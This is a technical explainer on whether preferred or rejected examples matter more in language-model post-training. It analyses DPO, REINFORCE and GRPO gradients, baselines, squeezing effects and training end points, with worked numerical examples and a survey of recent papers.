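# Do preferred or rejected examples matter more in training language models? Conflicting findings and what explains them

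## How models learn from good and bad answers, and where the findings conflict

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model generates an answer by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue a document but answers questions unreliably, so developers then post-train it to make it usable. Much of post-training consists of raising the probability of good answers and lowering the probability of bad ones.

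A positive update is a training step that raises the log-probability of a given answer, and a negative update is one that lowers it. Published studies disagree about which matters more, sometimes even for the same model. The effects of the two updates are also hard to separate because the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt sum to one. Lowering one answer's probability must therefore raise the probability of others, and the negative update itself does not specify which.

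### The stages of post-training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. People or other models write answers to prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and treats every answer in the data as good.

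Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons between answers. A person, or another model acting as judge, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The chosen answer is called the preferred example, and the other is called the rejected example. These labels only rank the two answers against each other, so both may be good or both may be poor.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs tasks whose results a program can check, such as math problems with a known final answer or code that comes with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the checker marks each one correct or incorrect. Each attempt is judged separately, so all of them can be correct, or none. The label applies to the whole attempt rather than to individual steps. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses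 a common scheme in which every token of an attempt receives the same reward, +1 or −1. If two pages of correct algebra end in an arithmetic slip that makes the answer wrong, the correct algebra is penalized too.

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. Training results depend a good deal on which policy wrote the training answers. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, call training on-policy when the answers come from the current model and off-policy otherwise. Off-policy answers can come from an older copy of the model, a different model or a person.

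Training can be off-policy to different degrees. Strictly on-policy training can use each batch of answers for only one step, because that step changes the model. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe the usual compromise, which is to take several steps on one batch and multiply each term by the answer's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. This correction is called importance sampling. Arnal and colleagues give practical reasons for going further off-policy. A reward for a coding or web-browsing task can take minutes or hours to arrive, and generating new answers takes a lot of computation. Training is most off-policy when it uses a preference dataset that someone collected once from several other models.

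### Four loss functions

A loss is the quantity that training reduces, and its gradient determines how each step changes the network's parameters. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO method explained below, puts the gradients of all the common methods into one form. Leaving aside how each method averages over tokens, every answer contributes

$$\text{coefficient} \times \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

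where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to that answer. The symbol $\nabla \log \pi$ stands for the direction in parameter space that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. A positive coefficient makes a positive update and a negative one a negative update. The methods differ in where the answers come from and in how they set the coefficient.

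**Log-likelihood.** Supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right],$$

the average negative log-probability of the answers in the dataset. Every answer has a coefficient of 1, and there are no negative updates. The same loss can serve in reinforcement learning. In RAFT, a form of rejection sampling that Xiong and colleagues study, the model writes several attempts per prompt, a checker filters out the incorrect ones, and the model trains on the rest as if they were demonstrations.

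**DPO.** Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a loss for preference pairs from an older two-step procedure. That procedure fits a separate reward model to people's comparisons. It then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ holds the language model near a frozen starting copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible model under this penalty satisfies

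$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. An answer's reward can therefore be expressed through the model's own probabilities. The standard statistical account of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the chance of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards. $Z$ cancels in that difference, and the separate reward model becomes unnecessary. Write $\hat r(y)$ for the part of the reward that remains, $\beta \log (\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. With $y_w$ for the preferred and $y_l$ for the rejected example, the loss is

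$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

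The same factor, $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w))$, scales the updates from both answers. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both $\hat r$ are zero and, with $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is 0.05. It falls to about 0.012 when the preferred answer's $\hat r$ is higher by 2, and rises to about 0.088 when the rejected answer's is higher by 2. The factor therefore gives more weight to pairs the model still misorders, but it always weights the two answers within a pair equally. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without this factor can make the model degenerate.

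However, equal coefficients do not guarantee that the two answers' log-probabilities change by equal amounts, because $\nabla \log \pi$ can be much larger for one answer than for the other. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected answer's log-probability falls more.

**REINFORCE.** This older policy-gradient algorithm, which Williams published in 1992, raises the expected reward of the model's own answers. Its update direction is

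$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[(r(y) - V)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right],$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $V$ is the baseline, a number subtracted from the reward before it multiplies the update. The difference $r(y) - V$ is the advantage, the signed weight that an answer receives. An answer counts as negative when its reward falls below the baseline, so the baseline decides which answers the model moves away from. Arnal and colleagues point out the two extremes for rewards of 0 and 1. With $V = 0$ only correct attempts have any effect, and with $V = 1$ only incorrect ones do.

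On-policy, the choice makes no difference to the average update, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y)\right] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The baseline adds or removes some multiple of this term, which is zero on average, so a good baseline only makes the estimate less noisy. The same identity implies that training on correct attempts alone and training on incorrect attempts alone give the same step when averaged over every answer the model could give. If real runs of the two kinds produce different results, the cause must be something this average leaves out. Possible causes include the small number of attempts per prompt, the finite size of each step, the reuse of a batch for several steps, and the clipping and length normalisation that practical algorithms add. The identity fails for off-policy answers, and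 the baseline then changes what the model learns, as both Arnal and colleagues and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) explain.

**GRPO.** Group relative policy optimisation takes its baseline from the attempts themselves. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and every token of attempt $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

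where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes attempts that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If all attempts in a group earn the same reward, the prompt contributes no policy update. How often that happens depends on the group size. When a model fails a problem 80% of the time, a group of four attempts contains no success in 41% of cases, and a group of eight in 17%. Xiong and colleagues sampled four attempts per prompt, Zhu and colleagues sampled eight, and the original *DeepSeekMath* experiments sampled 64, so runs described by the same method name can differ greatly in how much they learn from hard problems.

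GRPO also clips updates based on the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Once a positive update has raised this ratio above $1 + \varepsilon$, or a negative update has lowered it below $1 - \varepsilon$, the token stops contributing to the policy gradient. A separate penalty keeps the model close to the reference model.

### What "weight" can mean

Researchers who ask whether good or bad answers deserve more weight do not all vary the same thing. In the most literal sense, weight is a coefficient in the loss. For example, *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the advantages of either good or bad answers by factors from 0.2 to 5 and leaves the others unchanged. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) includes runs that give bad answers more weight than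 good ones.

The number of examples also acts as a weight. Eight answers with a coefficient of 1 each have as much total effect as one answer with a coefficient of 8, if their updates point in similar directions. One-sided experiments change the counts, even unintentionally, because a run that keeps only incorrect attempts has most of its data on hard problems and little on easy ones. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the balance with a negative-to-positive ratio that includes the counts. It divides the average size of the negative advantages by the average size of the positive ones, with both averages taken over the whole dataset, so the ratio equals the total weight on negative updates divided by the total weight on positive updates.

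Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and 80% of them fail, leaving two correct and eight incorrect.

| Rule for the coefficient | Each correct attempt | Each incorrect attempt | Total positive | Total negative | Negative-to-positive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward +1 or −1, no baseline | +1 | −1 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Reward 1 or 0, minus the group mean (0.2) | +0.8 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
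| Same, divided by the standard deviation (0.4), as in GRPO | +2 | −0.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

When 20% of attempts succeed, coefficients of equal size put four times as much total weight on the failures as on the successes. Subtracting the group mean restores the balance by giving each success four times the weight of each failure. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule in *Don't Let Gains FADE*: the total weight on either side is the weight per attempt times the share of attempts on that side. With the mean as baseline, this is $p(1-p)$ for both sides, where $p$ is the share of correct attempts. Without a baseline, the ratio of failure weight to success weight falls as the model improves. With the same settings, the ratio in the first row drops from 4 to 0.25 by the time 80% of attempts succeed.

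Baselines and clipping therefore both affect how much weight good and bad answers get, even when a baseline was meant only to reduce noise. This weighting is easy to overlook because it isn't listed among the loss coefficients. *ASymPO* (2026) describes how baselines and clipping work together. The advantages in a group sum to zero, but that isn't enough to balance the loss, because each advantage multiplies a term that depends on how probable the answer is. Clipping stops the current probabilities from drifting so far that either good or bad answers dominate the loss.

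Some experiments change the quality of the examples, and so which behaviour the model moves towards or away from. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) hold one side of each preference pair fixed and improve the other. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs built from smaller models, for instance a preferred example from a 3-billion-parameter model and a rejected example from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Neither experiment changes the form of the loss or needs more examples on one side than the other. Improving the preferred example also widens the gap between it and the rejected one, so an effect attributed to quality may come from the gap unless the researchers controlled for it.

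### Pass@k and entropy

Studies also disagree about what counts as improvement. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Sampling exactly $k$ answers gives a noisy figure, so Zhu and colleagues use a standard estimator: sample $n \geq k$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

over problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With two correct answers out of ten, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is about 0.78.

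The choice of $k$ can reverse the ranking of two models. If one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, and another solves every problem half of the time, both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At $k = 10$, the first still scores 0.5, while the second scores 0.999. Training that makes a model more consistent on problems it can already solve raises pass@1, but it can lower pass@k at large $k$ if the model stops producing rarer solutions.

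Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are over possible next tokens. At a single position it equals $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, where $v$ ranges over the vocabulary, and researchers usually report an average over many positions. It is zero when one token has all the probability, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when two tokens share it equally, and largest when every token is equally likely. Zhu and colleagues track it as a measure of diversity, but it is a loose measure because a model that spreads its probability over nonsense also has high entropy.

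### The conflicting claims

Differences in task cannot explain all of the disagreement. Zhu, Xiong and Tang, each with colleagues, all studied reinforcement learning on mathematics, and all three groups included the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Math. Pan and colleagues used DPO, as did Geng and colleagues. Huo and colleagues consider reused data, where the on-policy identity for the baseline no longer holds.

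| Claim | Source | Type of training |
|---|---|---|
| Negative-only training suffices | Zhu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
| Positive-only training is competitive | Xiong and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
| Either side alone does harm, on some models | Tang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
| The quality of preferred examples dominates | Pan and colleagues | DPO |
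| Pairs of weak answers still help | Geng and colleagues | DPO |
| Negative updates can destabilise training | Huo and colleagues; *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* | Reused old data; reinforcement learning with extra negative weight |

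## Mathematical analysis: what a single update does to the other answers

The claims in the table above describe whole training runs, which consist of many single steps. For one step, algebra gives the effect on every answer, including those the model did not sample. That effect depends as much on how likely the sampled answer already was as on whether the step rewards or penalises it.

### The softmax update

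Before choosing a token, a language model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the model samples token $s$ and training gives it the advantage $A$. The step then increases $A \log p_s$. With step size $\eta$, the logits change by

$$\Delta z_s = \eta A\,(1 - p_s), \qquad \Delta z_i = -\eta A\,p_i \quad (i \neq s).$$

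A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average logit does, with the average weighted by probability. For small steps,

$$\Delta p_i = p_i\Big(\Delta z_i - \sum_k p_k\,\Delta z_k\Big).$$

The average works out to $\eta A\,(p_s - C)$, where $C = \sum_k p_k^2$ is the sum of squared probabilities. Substituting it gives

$$\Delta p_i = \eta A\,p_i\,(C - p_s - p_i) \quad (i \neq s), \qquad \Delta p_s = \eta A\,p_s\,(1 + C - 2p_s).$$

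*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why reinforcement learning runs collapse. $C$ measures how peaked the distribution is. It is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability and small when many tokens share it.

In this example, a question has four possible one-token answers. Two are correct, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.05, and two are wrong, with probabilities 0.60 and 0.05. These probabilities give $C = 0.455$. The table shows the change in each probability per unit of step size, so a step of size 0.01 would change each probability by a hundredth of the figure shown.

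| Answer | Penalise the 0.60 answer | Penalise the wrong 0.05 answer | Reward the 0.30 answer | Reward the correct 0.05 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.30 | +0.134 | −0.032 | +0.257 | +0.032 |
| Correct, 0.05 | +0.010 | −0.018 | +0.005 | +0.068 |
| Wrong, 0.60 | −0.153 | +0.117 | −0.267 | −0.117 |
| Wrong, 0.05 | +0.010 | −0.068 | +0.005 | +0.018 |

Penalising the dominant wrong answer raises the probability of both correct answers, although the 0.30 answer receives 87% of the released probability. Penalising the unlikely wrong answer does harm, because only the dominant wrong answer gains. It gains more than the penalised answer loses, and the extra probability comes from the correct answers, whose combined probability falls by 0.049 per unit step.

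The formula implies that every other answer gains probability if the penalised answer has $p_s \geq C$. If $p_s < C$, any other answer with a probability below $C - p_s$ loses probability. The most likely answer always has $p_s \geq C$, so penalising it never lowers the probability of any other answer. An unlikely answer in a peaked distribution has $p_s$ far below $C$.

### Logits and probabilities

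Papers often argue from the change in logits, but an answer's logit can fall while its probability rises. When training rewards the 0.30 answer, the logit of the other correct answer falls by 0.05 per unit step. Its probability still rises slightly, because the probability-weighted average of the logits falls by more, 0.155, as a result of the 0.60 answer's logit falling by 0.60.

Zhu and colleagues give a word problem in which rewarding one correct token lowers the logits of all the others, including tokens that could also begin a correct solution. They conclude that rewarding correct attempts suppresses valid alternatives. By the formula, an alternative loses probability only when $p_s + p_i > C$, which usually means that the rewarded answer already dominates. Suppose training has moved the probabilities in the example to 0.80 and 0.05 for the correct answers and 0.10 and 0.05 for the wrong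 ones. Rewarding the 0.80 answer now lowers the probability of the rarer correct answer by 0.010 per unit step, whereas the same reward raised it slightly at the start.

The same caution applies to penalties. Penalising one token raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability. Zhu and colleagues argue that this helps negative updates preserve diversity, since the step favours alternatives that are already likely under the model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, derive the same proportionality but reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that penalties concentrate probability on already likely solutions at the expense of less likely valid ones. The example supports both readings, in different columns. Penalising the 0.60 answer spreads probability out, while penalising the wrong 0.05 answer concentrates it. In the second case,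 both correct answers lose probability even though their logits rise by 0.30 and 0.05.

The size of an update also depends on the form of the loss. In their token-level analysis, Zhu and colleagues use a loss that contains the token's probability rather than its logarithm. This multiplies each update by $p_s$, so the penalty on an answer with probability 0.05 is one-twentieth of the size shown in the table. REINFORCE doesn't have this factor, and neither does GRPO on the first step after sampling, so in those cases an unlikely wrong token gets the full penalty when the model samples it.

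YSS and colleagues tested the formula's predictions about entropy. They call a sampled token a peak if $p_s \geq C$ and a valley otherwise, and the theory predicts that entropy should usually rise after penalising a peak or rewarding a valley, and fall in the other two cases. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on mathematics problems while keeping only one of the four kinds of update at a time. The entropy moved as predicted:

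- **Rewarding peaks** was stable, but the reward soon stopped improving.
- **Rewarding valleys** raised entropy until the model produced increasingly random text.
- **Penalising peaks** led to the same kind of collapse.
- **Penalising valleys** often helped at first, then left the model confident and repetitive.

Positive updates are therefore not inherently safe, and negative updates don't always increase diversity. However, these runs are a harsher test than ordinary training because they keep only one kind of token, which removes updates that would normally offset one another.

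### The on-policy identity

If penalising an unlikely mistake does so much harm, one might expect training on failures alone to go wrong. On-policy, the model rarely samples unlikely mistakes, and the arithmetic works out exactly. The average update from rewarding successes changes the 0.30 answer by

$$0.30 \times 0.2565 + 0.05 \times 0.0315 = 0.0785,$$

and the average update from penalising failures changes it by

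$$0.60 \times 0.1335 - 0.05 \times 0.0315 = 0.0785.$$

The changes to the other three answers also match. Either way, the rarer correct answer gains 0.005, the dominant wrong answer loses 0.086 and the rarer wrong answer gains 0.002.

The proof needs nothing specific to softmax. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the short argument that the previous section used: the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples. Now split that average by correctness. For one prompt, let $p$ be the success rate and $q = 1 - p$ the failure rate, and let $g_S$ and $g_F$ be the mean log-probability gradients over correct and incorrect attempts. Then

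$$p\,g_S + q\,g_F = 0.$$

Suppose each correct attempt has the coefficient $w_S$ and each incorrect attempt the coefficient $-w_F$. The expected update is

$$w_S\,p\,g_S - w_F\,q\,g_F = (w_S + w_F)\,p\,g_S = (w_S + w_F)\,\nabla p.$$

The last step holds because $p\,g_S$ is the gradient of the success rate. Moving weight from successes to failures does not change the step for that prompt as long as the sum of the two weights stays the same. Changing the sum only makes the step longer or shorter.

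Zhu and colleagues compare two losses. The positive-only loss is minus the total probability of correct answers, or $-p$, and the negative-only loss is the total probability of incorrect answers, or $1 - p$. These differ by a constant, so their gradients are identical. Yet in the experiments, negative-only training kept the diversity that positive-only training lost.

One possible cause is that prompts get different weights. With the group's mean reward as baseline, a correct attempt has weight $1 - p$ and an incorrect one has weight $p$. A run that trains on only correct or only incorrect attempts keeps just one of these weights. YSS and colleagues derive the positive-only cases, and the same algebra applies to the negative-only case. The table gives the factor that multiplies $\nabla p$ for each prompt, ignoring sampling error in the group mean.

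| Update | Factor on $\nabla p$ | At 10% success | At 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 for correct attempts only, or −1 for incorrect ones only | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Mean baseline, correct attempts only | $1-p$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mean baseline, incorrect attempts only | $p$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Same as the second row, averaged over the correct attempts alone | $(1-p)/p$ | 9 | 0.11 |
| GRPO, both sides | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 3.3 | 3.3 |

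A positive-only run with a mean baseline therefore learns mostly from problems that the model usually fails, and a negative-only run learns mostly from problems that it usually solves. The two runs could produce models with different abilities even though their updates point in the same direction on every problem.

### Where real asymmetries must come from

The identity holds under four conditions, and ordinary training breaks most of them:

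- **Fresh samples.** The answers must come from the current model. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each of 1,024 problems and then split the batch into mini-batches of 256 for the updates, so only the first step on each batch was strictly on-policy.
- **Whole answers.** The update must use the log-probability of the whole answer, summed over its tokens. If each answer's gradient is divided by its own length, short answers count for more and the terms no longer cancel. Dropping selected tokens can have the same effect.
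- **No clipping.** Clipping applies a different bound to positive and negative updates.
- **No averaging over the selected subset.** Dividing by the number of correct attempts at a prompt multiplies the step by $1/p$. This keeps the direction for that prompt but changes how much it counts against the others.

Even when all four conditions hold, the identity describes only an average over many samples and very small steps. With a single attempt at the example question, rewarding a success and penalising a failure both raise the 0.30 answer by 0.079 on average. The standard deviation is 0.117 for the reward and 0.068 for the penalty, so the penalty gives a less noisy update in this example.

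Weaver and Tao report an older result by Dayan that makes this precise for a choice between two outputs, one right and one wrong. The baseline that minimises noise in this case equals the failure rate. For a problem with a 20% success rate, it gives each success a weight of 0.2 and each failure a weight of −0.8. The ratio of total negative to total positive weight is then 16, compared with 1 for the mean baseline, yet the average step is the same. The noise disappears because success and failure both lead to the same step. Real problems have too many possible answers for this to happen. Weaver and Tao's own theorem, which concerns tasks with a continuing stream of rewards, supports using the average reward as the baseline in the limit where later rewards count as much as immediate ones. Still, Dayan's case shows that heavy negative weight can be the best choice on a hard problem.

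Sampling noise can also do damage. On a problem that the model never solves, $g_F$ is zero, so penalising failures has no effect on average. But any given sample of eight failures still pushes the model away from those eight answers, in a direction that carries no information about how to succeed. Neither positive-only training nor GRPO updates the model on such a problem.

Rewards and penalties can also have different effects when steps are larger, because the logit change for the sampled answer is proportional to $1 - p_s$. Repeated rewards have less effect as the answer approaches certainty, while repeated penalties keep lowering the logit of a very unlikely answer by almost a full unit per unit step, and the logits of the other answers keep changing in response.

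### Squeezing

On-policy sampling limits how often training penalises an unlikely answer. A fixed preference dataset has no such limit, because another model or a person may have written the rejected example, and it may have been improbable under the model being trained from the start. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) studied this case and described an effect it named squeezing, in which a negative update on an already unlikely answer moves probability mostly to the answer that is already most likely.

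They prove part of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier with a softmax output and, in their version, fixed input features. For a penalty of any size, the penalised class must lose probability and the most likely of the other classes must gain. What happens to the remaining classes depends on the shape of the distribution. In a toy example with 50 classes, Ren and Sutherland tried three cases:

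- When all classes were about equally likely, the lost probability spread evenly over the others.
- When seven classes were fairly likely and the penalty fell on the top one, the probability went mostly to other likely classes.
- When the penalty fell on a class with a probability of roughly 0.00001, the top class rose sharply and every other class fell, including the other likely ones.

In the last case, the penalised class started with almost no probability, so nearly all of the top class's gain came from the other classes.

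In a language model, an update on one piece of text also changes the predictions for others. Ren and Sutherland write the change in log-probabilities as a product of three terms. The first is the gap between the model's prediction and the training target, which is the part the four-answer example captures. The second measures the similarity between the two contexts by how much the model's gradients for them overlap. The third keeps the probabilities summing to one. Their analysis assumes that the relative similarities stay fairly stable during training, which they checked in experiments.

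They then trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs, and regularly measured the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer, including ones that the models never trained on. During DPO, the preferred examples, the rejected examples and rephrased versions of both eventually became less likely. The rejected examples fell faster, so the models did learn to tell the two apart. To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland followed the text of each preferred example and added up the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. In supervised fine-tuning, the log-probability of the preferred examples themselves rose only from −130 to −90.

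The measurement is good evidence that the predictions became more peaked, but weaker evidence about what the model would write, because the most likely tokens at each point in someone else's text may not form an answer the model would ever produce. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the same process could explain why models repeat phrases after long DPO runs.

Two further tests support this account. Squeezing should be worse when the model starts out more confident and assigns lower probability to the rejected examples. Longer supervised fine-tuning on the preferred examples has both effects, and it did make the other answers lose probability faster once DPO began. The second test tried a remedy, fine-tuning on the rejected examples as well as the preferred ones so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO starts. With Qwen1.5-1.8B, the resulting model was slightly worse before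 DPO, winning 47% of comparisons against the standard procedure. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. The peak predictions also rose less than in the standard run. However, the remedy also doubles the number of answers in fine-tuning and changes the reference model, so the win rates don't measure the harm from squeezing alone.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes another remedy. It argues that squeezing occurs because negative updates enlarge prediction errors along the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and it introduces a training method that limits this curvature. Likelihood displacement is an observation about preferred examples, and squeezing is one possible mechanism behind it, so it is clearer to keep them separate, although the paper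 treats them as the same thing.

### What one step leaves out

The proof of squeezing covers a negative update on its own, but DPO always pairs a negative update with a positive one. In the four-answer example, suppose the correct 0.05 answer is preferred and the wrong 0.05 answer is rejected. Adding the two columns of the table gives +0.05 for the preferred answer, −0.05 for the rejected answer and exactly zero for the other two, so the squeezing disappears.

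Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation, which holds only while both updates act on the same context. Two long answers to one prompt share a context at their first token and usually diverge soon after. From then on, the negative update acts on text that the preferred example doesn't contain, so nothing cancels it. How much this affects the preferred example depends on how similarly the model processes the two texts, so the one-step theory cannot give a single figure for the size of the effect in DPO. Ren (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, and attributes squeezing to "improperly applied gradient ascent", which implies that some negative updates may not cause it.

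In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue against extending a one-step result to a whole training run. They accept that a single negative update shifts probability towards answers the model already favours. But the model changes after every step, and positive updates change which answers it favours, so the shift at one step may not persist at the next. From measurements during training, they found that the role of negative updates differed between DPO and GRPO, and between early and late training within DPO.

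The objection also applies to the more pessimistic claims about reinforcement learning. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that squeezing compounds in on-policy training, because once a valid solution becomes unlikely, the model stops sampling it and no reward can bring it back. They fed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the reference solutions to 1,000 problems and found that the next token of the solution was the model's most likely token 84% of the time and among its top eight 97% of the time. They infer that squeezing is guaranteed to eliminate about 16% of valid reasoning paths. That does not follow, because the model's most likely token may also have led to a correct solution, and because penalizing a dominant token raises the probability of all the alternatives. The loop they describe is possible, but analyzing a single update cannot show that training will enter it.

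## Mathematical analysis: where repeated training ends up

Predicting the result of a whole training run means adding up many steps while the model changes after each one. Nobody can do that exactly for a real network, but several groups have done it for a simplified model in which each prompt has a list of possible answers and training can adjust each answer's logit separately. Their results depend heavily on where the training answers come from. The balance between positive and negative weight has no effect on the average step if the model generates new answers for each step, but it determines whether training has an end point if training keeps reusing old answers.

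### Fixed data, reused without limit

Huo and colleagues analyse training that goes over the same answers repeatedly with the same advantages. For one prompt, let $W_+$ and $W_-$ be the total positive and negative weight, so that the negative-to-positive ratio is $\rho = W_-/W_+$. Let $m_+(y)$ be answer $y$'s share of the positive weight and $m_-(y)$ its share of the negative weight. By the softmax update, all the positive updates together change the logit of $y$ by $W_+(m_+(y) - \pi(y))$ per unit step, and all the negative updates change it by $-W_-(m_-(y) - \pi(y))$. The sum is

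$$\Delta z(y) = W_+ m_+(y) - W_- m_-(y) - (W_+ - W_-)\,\pi(y).$$

Training comes to rest where this is zero for every answer, which gives

$$\pi^*(y) = m_+(y) + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\big(m_+(y) - m_-(y)\big).$$

Without negative updates, the model ends up reproducing the positive data. Negative updates move it past the positive data, further away from the negative data.

The last term of the logit equation determines whether the model stays at this point. When positive weight dominates ($\rho < 1$), this term pushes an answer that has risen above its end point back down, with a strength proportional to $W_+ - W_-$. At $\rho = 1$ the term vanishes, and the logits change at a constant rate indefinitely unless the positive and negative data have identical frequencies. Above 1 the term changes sign and pushes the model away from any resting point that exists.

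Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and one makes up 70% of the positive data and 40% of the negative data.

| Ratio $\rho$ | What happens to this answer's probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | Settles at 0.70 |
| 0.1 | Settles at 0.73 |
| 0.25 | Settles at 0.80 |
| 0.4 | Settles at 0.90 |
| 0.5 to just under 1 | Approaches 1 without ever settling |
| 1 | Approaches 1, with log-odds growing at constant speed |
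| 2 | Approaches 1 if it starts above 0.1, and 0 if it starts below |

The formula reaches the limit of 1.0 at $\rho = 0.5$. A ratio below 1 therefore does not guarantee an end point, because the formula must also give every answer a probability between 0 and 1. At a ratio of 2, the outcome depends on the starting model. If that model gives the answer a probability of 0.05, training eliminates the answer, even though it is more common in the positive data than in the negative data.

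Common reinforcement learning settings have ratios at or above the critical value. The ratio is 1 for GRPO, and 4 for rewards of +1 and −1 without a baseline when one attempt in five succeeds. Neither setting causes problems while the attempts come from the current model, because of the on-policy identity. If training reused the same batch forever, GRPO's weights would produce endless drift, and the rewards without a baseline would leave no stable end point. In practice, developers discard each batch after a few clipped steps.

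The theorem's condition is also stricter than it looks when a checker has labelled the data. A wrong answer never appears among the correct attempts, so its $m_+$ is zero and the formula gives it a negative probability at any $\rho$ above zero. Training then keeps lowering that answer's logit. These penalties also keep affecting the correct answers, because each one raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, which favours whichever correct answer is already most probable.

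The logit equation gives the size of this effect. Suppose two correct answers make up 60% and 40% of the positive data, and a wrong answer appears only in the negative data. As the wrong answer vanishes, the gap between the two correct answers settles at $0.2/(1-\rho)$. Positive-only training ($\rho = 0$) leaves them at 60% and 40%, $\rho = 0.5$ moves them to 70% and 30%, and at $\rho = 0.8$ the less common one disappears. Penalising mistakes on reused data can therefore keep reducing the variety of correct answers long after the mistakes have gone. Zhu and colleagues reported that negative updates preserved diversity, but their runs used recent attempts.

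Huo and colleagues prove that under a constant penalty, a wrong answer's probability eventually falls exponentially with the number of training steps, and the push on its logit stays close to full strength even as that probability shrinks. They propose reducing the penalty once the answer has become unlikely, which slows the decline from exponential to polynomial.

A pull towards the reference model can also restore an end point. For a policy that draws a number from a bell curve, Huo and colleagues show that a pull of strength $\gamma$ does this whenever $\gamma > W_- - W_+$. With a positive weight of 1 and a negative weight of 1.5, any pull stronger than 0.5 is enough. In their equation, the pull has the same effect as adding positive examples centred on the reference model, so it lowers the effective ratio of negative to positive weight. However, it also keeps the model closer to where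 it started.

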